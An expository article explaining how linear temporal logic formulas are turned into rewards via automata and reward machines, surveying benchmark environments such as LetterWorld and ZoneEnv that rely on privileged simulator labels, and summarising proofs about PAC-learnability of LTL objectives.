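# Why temporal-logic reinforcement learning has stayed in gridworlds and labelled simulators

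## How a temporal-logic formula becomes a reward

In temporal-logic reinforcement learning, the designer writes the agent's objective as a formula about events and their order, such as "collect the coffee, then reach the desk, and never step on a plant". A program then converts the formula into the rewards from which the agent learns. The formulas are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify concurrent programs. Most published results come from gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells, and from labelled simulators, whose code reports at every step which of the formula's events are true. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) connect the field's preference for environments with finitely many states to the fact that the logic is discrete. This is one of several explanations, and weighing them requires some knowledge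 of how a formula becomes a reward.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Its environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ of the rewards along a run. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action but not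 on earlier ones.

The agent starts without knowing $T$. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm for this situation, keeps a table of estimates $q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and after every move it shifts one entry a little towards what the agent has just experienced:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. This guarantee requires the Markov restriction.

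Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, explain their method with an office gridworld that has coffee machines, a mail room, an office that takes deliveries and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. A smaller example, easier to trace by hand, is a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a coffee machine in cell 1 and a desk in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 3. A potted plant sits in an alcove above cell 4, and the agent steps on the plant if it moves up from that cell. Every move succeeds.

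### Propositions, labels and formulas

A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about the environment. The corridor needs three, so its vocabulary is $\mathcal{P} = \{\text{coffee}, \text{desk}, \text{plant}\}$. The labelling function connects this vocabulary to the environment. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, define it as a map

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

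where $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$. For each transition, $L$ returns the set of propositions that are true there. In the corridor it returns {coffee} when the agent enters cell 1, {desk} for cell 5, {plant} for the alcove and the empty set for everything else. Many papers label the state alone. Camacho and colleagues include the action and the previous state because some events, such as a movement, consist in a change of state.

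A run of the agent therefore leaves behind a sequence of labels, $\sigma = \sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, called a trace. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace. The original logic deals with infinite traces; De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the finite version, LTLf, which suits tasks that end. The simplest formula is a single proposition $a$. A designer builds longer formulas from shorter ones with four operators: "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "next" ($\mathsf{X}$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$). "Not" and "and" have their ordinary meanings, and the rest works as follows:

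- A proposition $a$ is true at step $i$ if $a \in \sigma_i$, that is, if the label at that step contains it.
- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") is true at step $i$ if there is a step $i+1$ and $\varphi$ is true there.
- $\varphi_1 \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi_2$ ("until") is true at step $i$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some step $j$ with $i \le j \le n$, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

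Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. "Eventually", $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, stands for $\text{true} \,\mathsf{U}\, \varphi$, and "always", $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, for $\neg\mathsf{F}\,\neg\varphi$. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at step 0. The coffee task becomes

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$$

A run satisfies the formula if the agent is at the coffee machine at some step and at the desk at that step or later, and no step's label contains the plant.

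Familiar formulas can change meaning on finite traces. "Always eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, is the usual way to require that $\varphi$ keep happening forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that $\varphi$ be true at the last step.

### From the formula to an automaton, and from there to rewards

A learning agent can check a formula against a trace without storing the entire trace, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one at a time and changes state as it goes. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) writes the automaton as a tuple $(2^{\mathcal{P}}, Q, q_0, \delta, F)$, where $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of possible labels, $Q$ is the set of automaton states,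 $q_0$ is the initial state, $\delta : Q \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to Q$ is the transition function and $F$ is the set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in a state of $F$ after the last label, which happens exactly when the formula is true of the trace. Free tools such as Spot and LTLf2DFA translate formulas into automata.

The automaton for the coffee task has four states.

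- In $q_0$ the agent has no coffee yet. The label {coffee} leads to $q_1$, {plant} leads to $q_3$, and anything else, including {desk}, leaves the automaton where it is.
- In $q_1$ the agent has coffee. The label {desk} leads to $q_2$ and {plant} to $q_3$.
- $q_2$ is the accepting state: the agent has delivered the coffee. Only {plant} leads out of it, to $q_3$.
- $q_3$ means that the agent has stepped on the plant. No label leads out.

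What remains is to attach numbers. A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions also pay out rewards. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it adds to the automaton a function $\delta_r : Q \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$, so that the current automaton state and the current label together fix the reward. (In their general form each state of the machine supplies a whole reward function over transitions, which allows finer payments within a stage.) For the coffee task the machine pays 1 on the transition from $q_1$ to $q_2$ and 0 everywhere else, and the episode ends on arrival in $q_2$ or $q_3$. One successful run looks like this:

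| Move | Label | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3 to 2 | ∅ | $q_0 \to q_0$ | 0 |
| cell 2 to 1 | {coffee} | $q_0 \to q_1$ | 0 |
| cell 1 to 2 | ∅ | $q_1 \to q_1$ | 0 |
| cell 2 to 3 | ∅ | $q_1 \to q_1$ | 0 |
| cell 3 to 4 | ∅ | $q_1 \to q_1$ | 0 |
| cell 4 to 5 | {desk} | $q_1 \to q_2$ | 1 |

Whether the episode ends at the desk is a design choice that affects how much reward the agent can collect. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the reward at every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula, so an agent that stays at the desk after delivering its coffee collects 1 repeatedly. For designers who want to judge the run as a whole, the paper adds a "stop" action and gives the reward only after the agent has taken that action.

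Finite memory also limits a reward machine to rewards that depend on patterns in the agent's history that a regular expression could describe. It can reward delivering coffee twice, since two extra states can keep count, but it cannot give a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell.

### Why the agent needs the automaton state

Suppose the agent walks from cell 3 straight to cell 5 without coffee. Its last move, from cell 4 to cell 5, has the same state, action and next state as the last move in the table, but the automaton is still in $q_0$, so the reward is 0. When defined over the environment's own states, the reward therefore depends on the history, and the environment is no longer an MDP. It is what Brafman and colleagues call a non-Markovian reward decision process, with a reward function $R : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R}$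 that takes the entire sequence of states and actions as input.

A designer who tries to avoid this with ordinary rewards on cells runs into problems. Suppose entering the desk cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each entry into cell 1 gives a bonus to draw the agent to the coffee machine. Take $\gamma = 0.9$. With a bonus of 0.1, fetching the coffee first is worth 0.68 from the start and walking directly to the desk is worth 0.90, so the best policy skips the coffee. With a bonus of 0.3, the best policy is to step in and out of cell 1 forever, which is worth 1.42. No bonus in between works, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, and fetching the coffee before going to the desk requires the agent to go left from cell 3 on the way out and right on the way back.

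The remedy is to add the automaton state to what the agent observes. The product MDP has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states, and its transition probabilities are

$$T'\bigl((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\bigr) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta\bigl(q, L(s,a,s')\bigr) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The environment component moves as before, and the automaton component changes according to the label. In the product, moving right from (cell 4, $q_0$) gives a reward of 0, and moving right from (cell 4, $q_1$) gives a reward of 1. These are now different states, so the reward is Markovian again. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used the same idea of enlarging the state in 1996, and showed that an optimal policy for an equivalent enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original history-dependent problem. Brafman and colleagues cite that result and prove that the product with the automata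 is such an equivalent MDP when the rewards come from formulas of this kind.

Q-learning then needs almost no change. The agent keeps track of the current automaton state, updates it from the label after each move, and stores its estimates as $q(s,q,a)$ instead of $q(s,a)$. It doesn't need the product to be built in advance. In the corridor, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal values for cell 3 are 0.59 for left and 0.48 for right in $q_0$, and 0.73 for left and 0.90 for right in $q_1$. Because the table has separate entries for cell 3 in each automaton state, the agent goes left from that cell until the automaton reaches $q_1$, and right afterwards.

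### Tasks that never end

Some objectives have no last step, such as "visit the mail room and the desk again and again, for ever". These need the formula's original interpretation, over infinite traces, and a different rule for acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run passes through accepting states infinitely often. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, that is deterministic except for certain optional jumps. A formula such as "eventually stay in $a$ for ever, or eventually stay in $b$ for ever" needs such a jump, because no finite stretch of behaviour is enough to tell whether the final stay has begun. In the product MDP the jump becomes an extra action, so the agent has to guess whether the final stay has begun.

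The rewards are less obvious here, since no single moment completes the task. Bozkurt and colleagues give a reward of $1 - \gamma_B$ at each visit to an accepting state, and discount by $\gamma_B$ at those states and by $\gamma$ elsewhere. If $\gamma$ were 1, a run with $b$ visits would collect $1 - \gamma_B^{\,b}$, and infinitely many visits would add up to exactly 1. Ten visits and then no more would yield about 0.10 when $\gamma_B$ is 0.99, and about 0.01 when it is 0.999. The return therefore separates runs that satisfy the formula from runs that do not when both factors are close to 1 and $\gamma$ is much closer than $\gamma_B$. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the value of a policy tends to its probability of satisfying the formula. At any fixed discount factors, the value only approximates that probability, and how closely depends on the environment, which the agent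 does not know.

### What the approach promises

The usual alternative is a reward function that someone writes and adjusts by hand. According to *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019), the user has to encode the whole task in the reward and often has to shape it further before the learning algorithm converges. The corridor bonus is a small example of this problem. Another alternative is to learn the reward from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of runs. The designer then doesn't have to write the reward, but the result is typically a neural network that outputs a score, with no separate definition of success to check it against.

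A formula has a fixed meaning. The English instruction "never step on a plant" leaves open whether the rule still applies after the delivery. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$ applies through the end of the trace, so a designer who wants a different rule has to write a different formula. Even specialists make mistakes when they paraphrase formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" swaps its two arguments, but the formal definition next to it gives the correct order. A designer can still write a formula that doesn't express what they had in mind, but two people who disagree about whether a run satisfies it can check the definition.

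A reward can also combine several formulas. Brafman and colleagues specify it as a list of pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$, each with its own automaton, so a new formula adds one component to the product without changing the rest. They show that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined product is too. Camacho and colleagues go further by compiling several specification languages into a common format, reward machines, so that one learning algorithm can work with all of them.

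The third attraction is that anyone can check satisfaction after the fact by running the automaton over a recorded trace. But whether training produces a policy that passes this check depends on the reward values in the reward machine. Imagine a second office where the agent can do the job in six moves with a one-in-ten chance of ending on the plant, or in eight moves with no risk. If success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the risky route has an expected return of $0.9 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.53$ and the safe route $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. The optimal policy therefore takes the six-move route, even though the eight-move route would satisfy the formula every time.

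In *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of $-\infty$ for a violation and state that an optimal policy is then guaranteed to satisfy the formula if that is possible. This works in the two-route office, since any chance of hitting the plant makes the expected return $-\infty$. But in an office where every route carries some small risk, an agent that stands still gets a return of 0, which is higher than that of any agent that attempts the delivery. So the formula defines what counts as success, but the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise failure.

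### What the construction needs

All of this takes several inputs for granted, and each is a candidate reason why the field has stayed in simple environments.

The first input is a vocabulary. Someone has to decide which facts matter, in this case coffee, desk and plant. A task that depends on any other fact, such as whether the cup is full or a colleague is standing in the way, cannot be stated until someone adds that fact to the vocabulary.

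The labels must also be correct. Camacho and colleagues assume that the agent can always detect whether each proposition is true. This is easy to satisfy in a gridworld, where the labelling function looks up names by coordinates. Olivieri and colleagues give the harder example of a warehouse robot whose single proposition "at the right box" combines a distance below some radius, a particular item number and a weight under 10. Each part needs its own hand-written code, which they regard as an error-prone black box. Labelling is harder still from camera images than from coordinates. The product MDP has no mechanism for correcting a wrong label. If {coffee} appears once by mistake in cell 4, the automaton moves to $q_1$, and the agent's next step to the desk earns a reward of 1 even though it has no coffee.

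The automaton also has to be small enough to use. One with four states is manageable, but *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

An agent needs reward often enough to learn from it, but the coffee machine gives reward only at the end. If every estimate in the agent's table starts at zero, the first successful run in the corridor changes only the estimate for the last move. The second run passes some of that value back to the move before it, so an agent that repeats the same six-move route needs six successes before the estimate for its first move rises above zero. Brafman and colleagues noted in 2017 that the reward comes as a surprise at the end of the sequence, and proposed looking for ways to give some of it earlier. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards,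 is one way to do this.

Finally, the agent needs enough experience of an environment whose dynamics it does not know. Bozkurt and colleagues assume that it does not even know which transitions are possible. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires infinitely many visits to every combination of environment state, automaton state and action. In the corridor, the agent can reach half of the interesting combinations only after it finds the coffee machine. Until then, it learns nothing about how to walk with coffee in hand, unless it uses counterfactual updates, which reuse each move for every automaton state. Gathering enough experience in six cells takes minutes at most, but in a real building every visit takes longer and wears the robot.

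## The environments the field tests on

Published experiments use larger worlds than a five-cell corridor, but their simulators produce labels in much the same way. Researchers tend to reuse worlds from earlier papers, so the same few appear repeatedly. The important features of each are what the agent observes, how it acts, and how the simulator determines which propositions are true.

### The office, crafting and water worlds

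In the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent observes which cell it is in and moves one cell up, down, left or right. The eight propositions are coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations, A to D. Each is true when the agent stands on a cell with that mark, so the agent picks up coffee by reaching a coffee cell. The four tasks are to deliver the coffee, deliver the mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, in each case without breaking a decoration. The same tasks already appear in the supplement to *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in RL* (2018), the paper that introduced reward machines.

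Andreas, Klein and Levine built the crafting gridworld for their 2017 work on policy sketches, which are ordered lists of subgoals. The agent collects wood, grass and iron and uses them at a toolshed, a workbench or a factory. The propositions are eight events, such as "got wood" and "used the factory". Toro Icarte and colleagues kept the ten original tasks but removed unnecessary constraints on the order of subgoals. For example, their agent can fetch the iron and wood for a bridge in either order before it uses the factory. The longest task, getting a gem, takes five events.

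The water world is a continuous two-dimensional box in which coloured balls drift at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is a white ball that can accelerate in any of four directions. Because it observes positions and velocities as real numbers, it needs a neural network rather than a table of estimates. There are six propositions, one for touching a ball of each colour: red, green, blue, cyan, yellow and magenta. A typical task is to touch red, then green, then blue, with no other colour in between.

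Toro Icarte and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, in which the agent controls a simulated running robot by choosing the force on each of its six joints. Each proposition corresponds to a marked point that the robot passes along a track. Researchers have therefore been using continuous environments as well as gridworlds for years.

### Letters, zones and a robot arm

Much recent work trains a multi-task LTL policy, a single policy that takes a formula as input and should be able to carry out formulas it has not seen. The standard environments for such policies shuffle their layout at the start of every episode. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues introduced two of them, LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, in 2021. In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rebuilt both, along with two newer environments, for a benchmark suite and specified all four in detail.

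LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. The agent sees the whole grid, centred on itself, as 13 layers of zeros and ones, one for each letter and one for the agent. It moves in four directions, and if it walks off one edge it comes back on the opposite side. A letter's proposition is true while the agent stands on that letter. The simulator discards any layout in which the agent could reach some cell only by crossing a letter, because a formula that forbids that letter might then be impossible to satisfy.

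ZoneEnv is a square plane, 6.6 metres on each side, with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. The agent is a point robot that pushes itself forward and controls how fast it turns. Its observation has 69 numbers, 64 of them from a simulated LiDAR that gives 16 readings for each colour, one per direction. Each reading gets stronger as the nearest zone of that colour gets closer. The other five numbers describe the robot's motion. A real LiDAR measures distances to solid surfaces, so it would not detect a coloured patch on the floor, let alone sort its readings by colour. ZoneEnv's observation therefore already contains the result of a recognition step that a physical robot would have to carry out.

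The labels come from a comparison of distances. If $p$ is the robot's position and $C_{\text{blue}}$ holds the centres of the two blue zones, then

$$\text{blue} \in L(s) \iff \min_{c \in C_{\text{blue}}} \lVert p - c \rVert \le 0.4 \text{ m}.$$

The simulator has the exact values of $p$ and every $c$. A robot whose position estimate was accurate only to within 10 centimetres could get this test wrong anywhere in the outer 10 centimetres of a zone, which is 44% of the zone's area. FlatWorld, a simpler plane with coloured regions, works similarly but lets the regions overlap, so two colours can be true at once.

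FrankaZoneEnv moves the zones into three dimensions. A simulated Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, has to move its gripper to coloured spheres in a given order. There are eight spheres by default, one per colour, each with a radius of 7 centimetres. A colour's proposition is true while the centre of the grip is inside its sphere. Each action is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, which a separate controller converts into joint movements. The agent observes 72 numbers, including the exact relative position of every sphere. The spheres have no physical surface, so the arm passes through them and never has to grasp anything.

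Warehouse comes closest to an everyday task. A point robot moves around a plane of the same size as ZoneEnv, with four vases, four crates, two storage regions and a door area. At each step it chooses a force, a turning speed and one of five interactions: do nothing, pick up or drop a vase, pick up or drop a crate. It can pick up an object from up to 20 centimetres away. The five propositions are the three regions plus "carrying a vase" and "carrying a crate". The observation has 47 numbers, including a carrying flag for each kind of object, so the agent can read two of the five propositions directly from its input.

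The labels in these worlds are also much simpler than the formal definition permits. With 12 propositions, LetterWorld could produce $2^{12} = 4096$ labels, but only 13 occur, because the agent stands on at most one letter at a time. ZoneEnv produces 5 of 16 possible labels, and FrankaZoneEnv produces 9 of 256. Warehouse, where the robot can stand in a region while holding both a vase and a crate, produces 16 of 32.

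### The line of code that supplies the labels

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, offer another benchmark suite, with 19 variants of LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot-arm world. Users can limit how far the agent sees, make the zones move, put several agents into one world, or replace the point robot with a car or a four-legged walker. The suite's example code shows exactly where the labels enter. After each action the simulator returns an observation, a reward (zero unless the user defines one), two signals for the end of the episode and a collection of extra information called `info`. The next line of the program reads the labels:

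```
active_propositions = info["propositions"]
```

The simulator fills in this entry from its own record of the task, not from what the agent observes. In the navigation worlds it checks the agent's position against the regions, and in the arm world it uses contact information and the state of the arm. A user can swap the LiDAR in ZoneEnv for images from a forward-facing camera, and `info["propositions"]` will still contain the correct colours. The camera makes the task harder for the policy, which has to find the zones in an image, but the labelling is as easy as before.

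Such information, which is available inside the simulator but would not come from a real sensor, is called privileged state. Some of it also reaches the policy through the structure of the observations. Guo and colleagues divide every observation into a part about the propositions, such as the readings for the coloured zones, and a part about only the robot. This suits methods that handle the two parts separately, but someone has to know in advance which sensor readings belong to which proposition.

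The environment also supplies the propositions that formulas can use. Users of SpecRLBench can choose a different set of propositions when they start the simulator, but a trained policy is tied to the set it was trained on. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL* that existing multi-task methods can follow new formulas but not formulas with new propositions, and they propose a method meant to handle both.

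### Seven works from 2025 and 2026

The table covers the two benchmark suites, four methods that Jackermeier and colleagues reimplement in their suite, and Olivieri and colleagues' work on richer formulas. The four methods are DeepLTL (2024), which Jackermeier and Abate presented at a conference in 2025; GenZ-LTL (2025), by the team behind SpecRLBench; SemLTL (2026), by Abate and colleagues; and StructLTL (2026), by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues. Each entry in the last column applies only to the environments listed in its row.

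| Work | Environments | What the agent observes | Source of the labels | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepLTL* | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv | letter grid; LiDAR sorted by colour | simulator state | no |
| GenZ-LTL | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv | the same, cut down by hand to the current subgoal | simulator state | no |
| SemLTL | ConveyorWorld | grid | simulator state | no |
| StructLTL | Warehouse, a variant of ZoneEnv | LiDAR sorted by object type or colour | simulator state | no |
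| Guo and colleagues | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, robot arm | letter grid, LiDAR, camera, exact distances and directions | simulator state | no |
| Jackermeier and colleagues | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, FrankaZoneEnv, Warehouse | letter grid, LiDAR, exact relative positions | simulator state | no |
| Olivieri and colleagues | continuous-control tasks | numerical state variables | a solver that checks the user's formula against those variables | none claimed |

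The table is a narrow convenience sample. Six of the seven works come from two teams with overlapping authors, one around Oxford and one in Boston, and they share environments, so the table can't show what fraction of the field relies on simulator labels. It also omits the work most likely to do without them. Jackermeier and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Pannacci and colleagues that learns the labels together with the policy, and other researchers have run trials on physical robots. A list of test environments also can't show that a method would fail elsewhere, since its authors may never have tried it there. The table does show that anyone who starts a project with either suite gets exact labels by default.

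### Grids and privileged labels

The claim that this field "stays in gridworlds" conflates the shape of the environments with the source of their labels. The evidence supports different conclusions about each.

Recent work has mostly moved beyond gridworlds. Only one of the four main worlds in JAXOLOTL is a grid, and SpecRLBench includes a four-legged robot whose agent controls the torque at each leg joint. Olivieri and colleagues cite seven works, dated 1996 to 2020, as evidence of a preference for finite state spaces, and they credit labelling functions with making continuous ones possible. Because the automaton takes only labels as input, researchers could move to continuous states without changing the logic, as long as someone supplied the labelling function.

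The dependence on privileged labels has lasted much longer. Jackermeier and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that every method they evaluate assumes known propositions and an accurate labelling function with access to privileged state. They note that GenZ-LTL needs to know only the space from which the propositions come, not the propositions themselves. They add that most of the related methods they survey make similar assumptions, and they name learned or uncertain labelling functions as an open problem. They built the environments and several of the methods, so their description of what the methods need carries some weight.

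Olivieri and colleagues are a partial exception. Their formulas contain conditions such as "the squared distance to the box is less than $r^2$", which a general-purpose solver evaluates, so the user doesn't write separate code for each label. This removes a source of programming errors and makes specifications easier to reuse for other tasks. But the solver still needs the values of the variables, and in a warehouse a camera or another sensor would have to supply them.

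Labelling a continuous world can be almost as easy as labelling a grid. ZoneEnv is harder to control than LetterWorld because the robot has momentum and has to steer, but deciding which proposition is true takes only a few distance calculations, compared with one table lookup in LetterWorld. In a real office, nobody could write a similarly short rule for deciding from camera pixels whether a cup is full.

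### Why researchers choose these worlds

One reason researchers give for reusing environments is that it makes results comparable. Jackermeier and colleagues complain that earlier studies used different environments, evaluation procedures and low-level code, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better algorithm. They therefore reuse known environments, take most of the tasks for the older ones from the literature, and run all the methods in the same framework. This makes sense for each new study, but it also keeps the old environments in use, because anyone who switches to a new one has to rerun every competing method there.

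Researchers can also compute the best solution to a small world. For the office gridworld, Toro Icarte and colleagues found the optimal policies beforehand with value iteration, which computes optimal values from a complete model of the environment. They then scaled their scores so that 1 means optimal, and could see that their hierarchical method, which learned fastest at first, settled on worse than optimal policies. They had no optimal policy for the water world, so they scaled scores there by the best run of any method they tried, and a score of 1 means only that no other run did better. Guo and colleagues make a similar comparison to the office one in LetterWorld, using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the fewest steps needed for a sequence of letters.

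Experiments also take far longer in some environments than in others. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that plain Q-learning on a single task took 2.5 seconds on one processor core in the office world and just under a minute in the crafting world. Single-task runs in the water world took at least three hours on a graphics processor, and HalfCheetah runs took between about five and eight hours. The team did 60 independent runs in the office world but only 20 in the water world. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so a faster environment gives more reliable averages by allowing more runs.

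JAXOLOTL greatly reduces training time in continuous worlds. On consumer hardware, training ten DeepLTL policies in ZoneEnv took 14 hours with the original code and takes 8.2 minutes with the new version. For GenZ-LTL, the time fell from 13.4 hours to 3.7 minutes. To get these speeds, Jackermeier and colleagues compiled the environment, the task representations and the learning algorithm into a single program for a graphics processor, and they replaced ZoneEnv's physics engine with a simpler model of a moving point. Training time is therefore a weaker reason than it was to prefer a grid over a plane with zones. Computing time is still a reason to prefer simulator labels, because a distance check adds almost nothing to the running time of a compiled program, whereas an image-recognition model would have to run at each of millions of training steps.

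A further reason Guo and colleagues give is that they want to test temporal requirements, not manual skill, so their arm world leaves out grasping and placing. Exact labels help with this too. If an agent breaks a rule in SpecRLBench, a faulty label cannot be the cause, so they can look for the problem in the policy or in the way it represents the formula. Exact labels also let them score every run automatically. In a real building, someone would first have to determine whether the agent had stepped on a plant.

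More realistic simulators exist. Guo and colleagues discuss CALVIN and LIBERO, two benchmarks in which simulated robots follow instructions in ordinary language, but set them aside because such benchmarks are typically built to evaluate vision-language models, not generalisation across formulas. They describe their own environments as "relatively abstract" and say that environments closer to real applications would give a more realistic picture of practical performance.

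## Proofs about learning in unknown environments

Researchers may test in simple worlds because those worlds are convenient, or because every method fails in harder ones. We can't tell which from experiments alone, since someone may always invent a better method, but a proof also covers algorithms that nobody has tried. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most LTL formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it has some information about the environment's transition probabilities.

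### What counts as learnable

An agent that learns from chance events can be unlucky, so no algorithm finds the best policy every time. The usual standard is therefore "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user picks two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The value $V^{\pi}$ of a policy is the probability that its runs satisfy the formula, and $V^*$ is the highest value that any policy can reach. After $N$ sampled transitions the algorithm outputs a policy $\hat\pi$, which has to meet the condition

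$$\Pr\bigl(V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^* - \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine training runs in ten must end with a policy whose chance of success is within five percentage points of the best. Learning counts as sample-efficient if $N$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of actions. The polynomial can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. A single algorithm must meet these requirements in every environment and for every labelling function.

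Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps $H$ is always enough to determine whether it is true. For example, $\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{coffee}$, "coffee now and at the next step", is finitary with $H = 2$. Neither $\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}$ nor $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$ is finitary, because an agent that hasn't reached the desk or stepped on the plant after a million steps may still do so later. The coffee task contains requirements of both these kinds.

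Moving to finite traces doesn't help by itself. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, an LTLf goal amounts to reaching one of a set of target states, and a finite run can still be arbitrarily long. The coffee task becomes finitary only with a deadline.

### Two rooms that differ in one rare event

Two small environments show why. Each has three states, a room, a desk and a pit, and the room has two levers. In the first environment, pulling the left lever sends the agent to the desk with probability $p$, and pulling the right lever drops it into the pit with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays in the room and can pull again. In the second environment the levers are swapped. The agent can't leave the desk or the pit, and the formula is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk}$.

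The best policy is to keep pulling the good lever, which succeeds with probability 1 however small $p$ is. But the agent has to find out which lever is good, and its observations are the same in both environments until it first leaves the room.

The proof turns this into a bound on $N$. Any policy that keeps pulling levers leaves the room sooner or later, and whichever lever it leaves by leads to the desk in one environment and to the pit in the other. Its success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so for $\varepsilon$ below one half no policy is near-optimal in both. An algorithm that has seen no exit can do no better than guess, and in at least one of the environments its guess is right at most half the time. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. The algorithm's failure probability in that environment is then at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$,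 which must not exceed $\delta$, and rearranging gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Take $p$ as one in a million. After a thousand pulls, the agent has seen an exit with a probability of only about 0.1%. After a million pulls the figure is 63%, which is still too low for $\delta = 0.1$. The bound for that $\delta$ works out as follows:

| $p$ | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
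| 0.1 | 16 |
| one in a thousand | 1,609 |
| one in a million | about 1.6 million |
| one in a billion | about 1.6 billion |

A fast simulator can handle any single row, but the agent isn't told which row applies, and the table continues indefinitely. For any $N$ a designer chooses, some value of $p$ makes it too small. Every row has three states, so no formula based only on the numbers of states and actions can give an $N$ that is always large enough. The proof holds even if the agent can sample any state and action without first having to reach that state.

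To cover every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues build the same trap out of labels. Each such formula has some cycle of labels that can repeat any finite number of times without settling whether the formula holds. For $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$, the cycle is the empty label. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but a plant can still appear after any finite number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues put the repeating labels in the room and the two possible endings behind the levers. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a related result, but only that some safety formula is not PAC-learnable. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each formula separately, so they can say exactly which formulas are PAC-learnable.

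A deadline removes the difficulty because it makes the rare event unimportant. Suppose the task is to reach the desk within 100 pulls and $p$ is one in a million. The best policy succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so an agent that never touches a lever is within $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of the optimum. For finitary formulas, the proof turns the formula into an automaton that gives a reward of 1 on acceptance and applies an existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks. The number of samples needed is polynomial in $H$ and the size of the environment, but it also depends on the size of the automaton.

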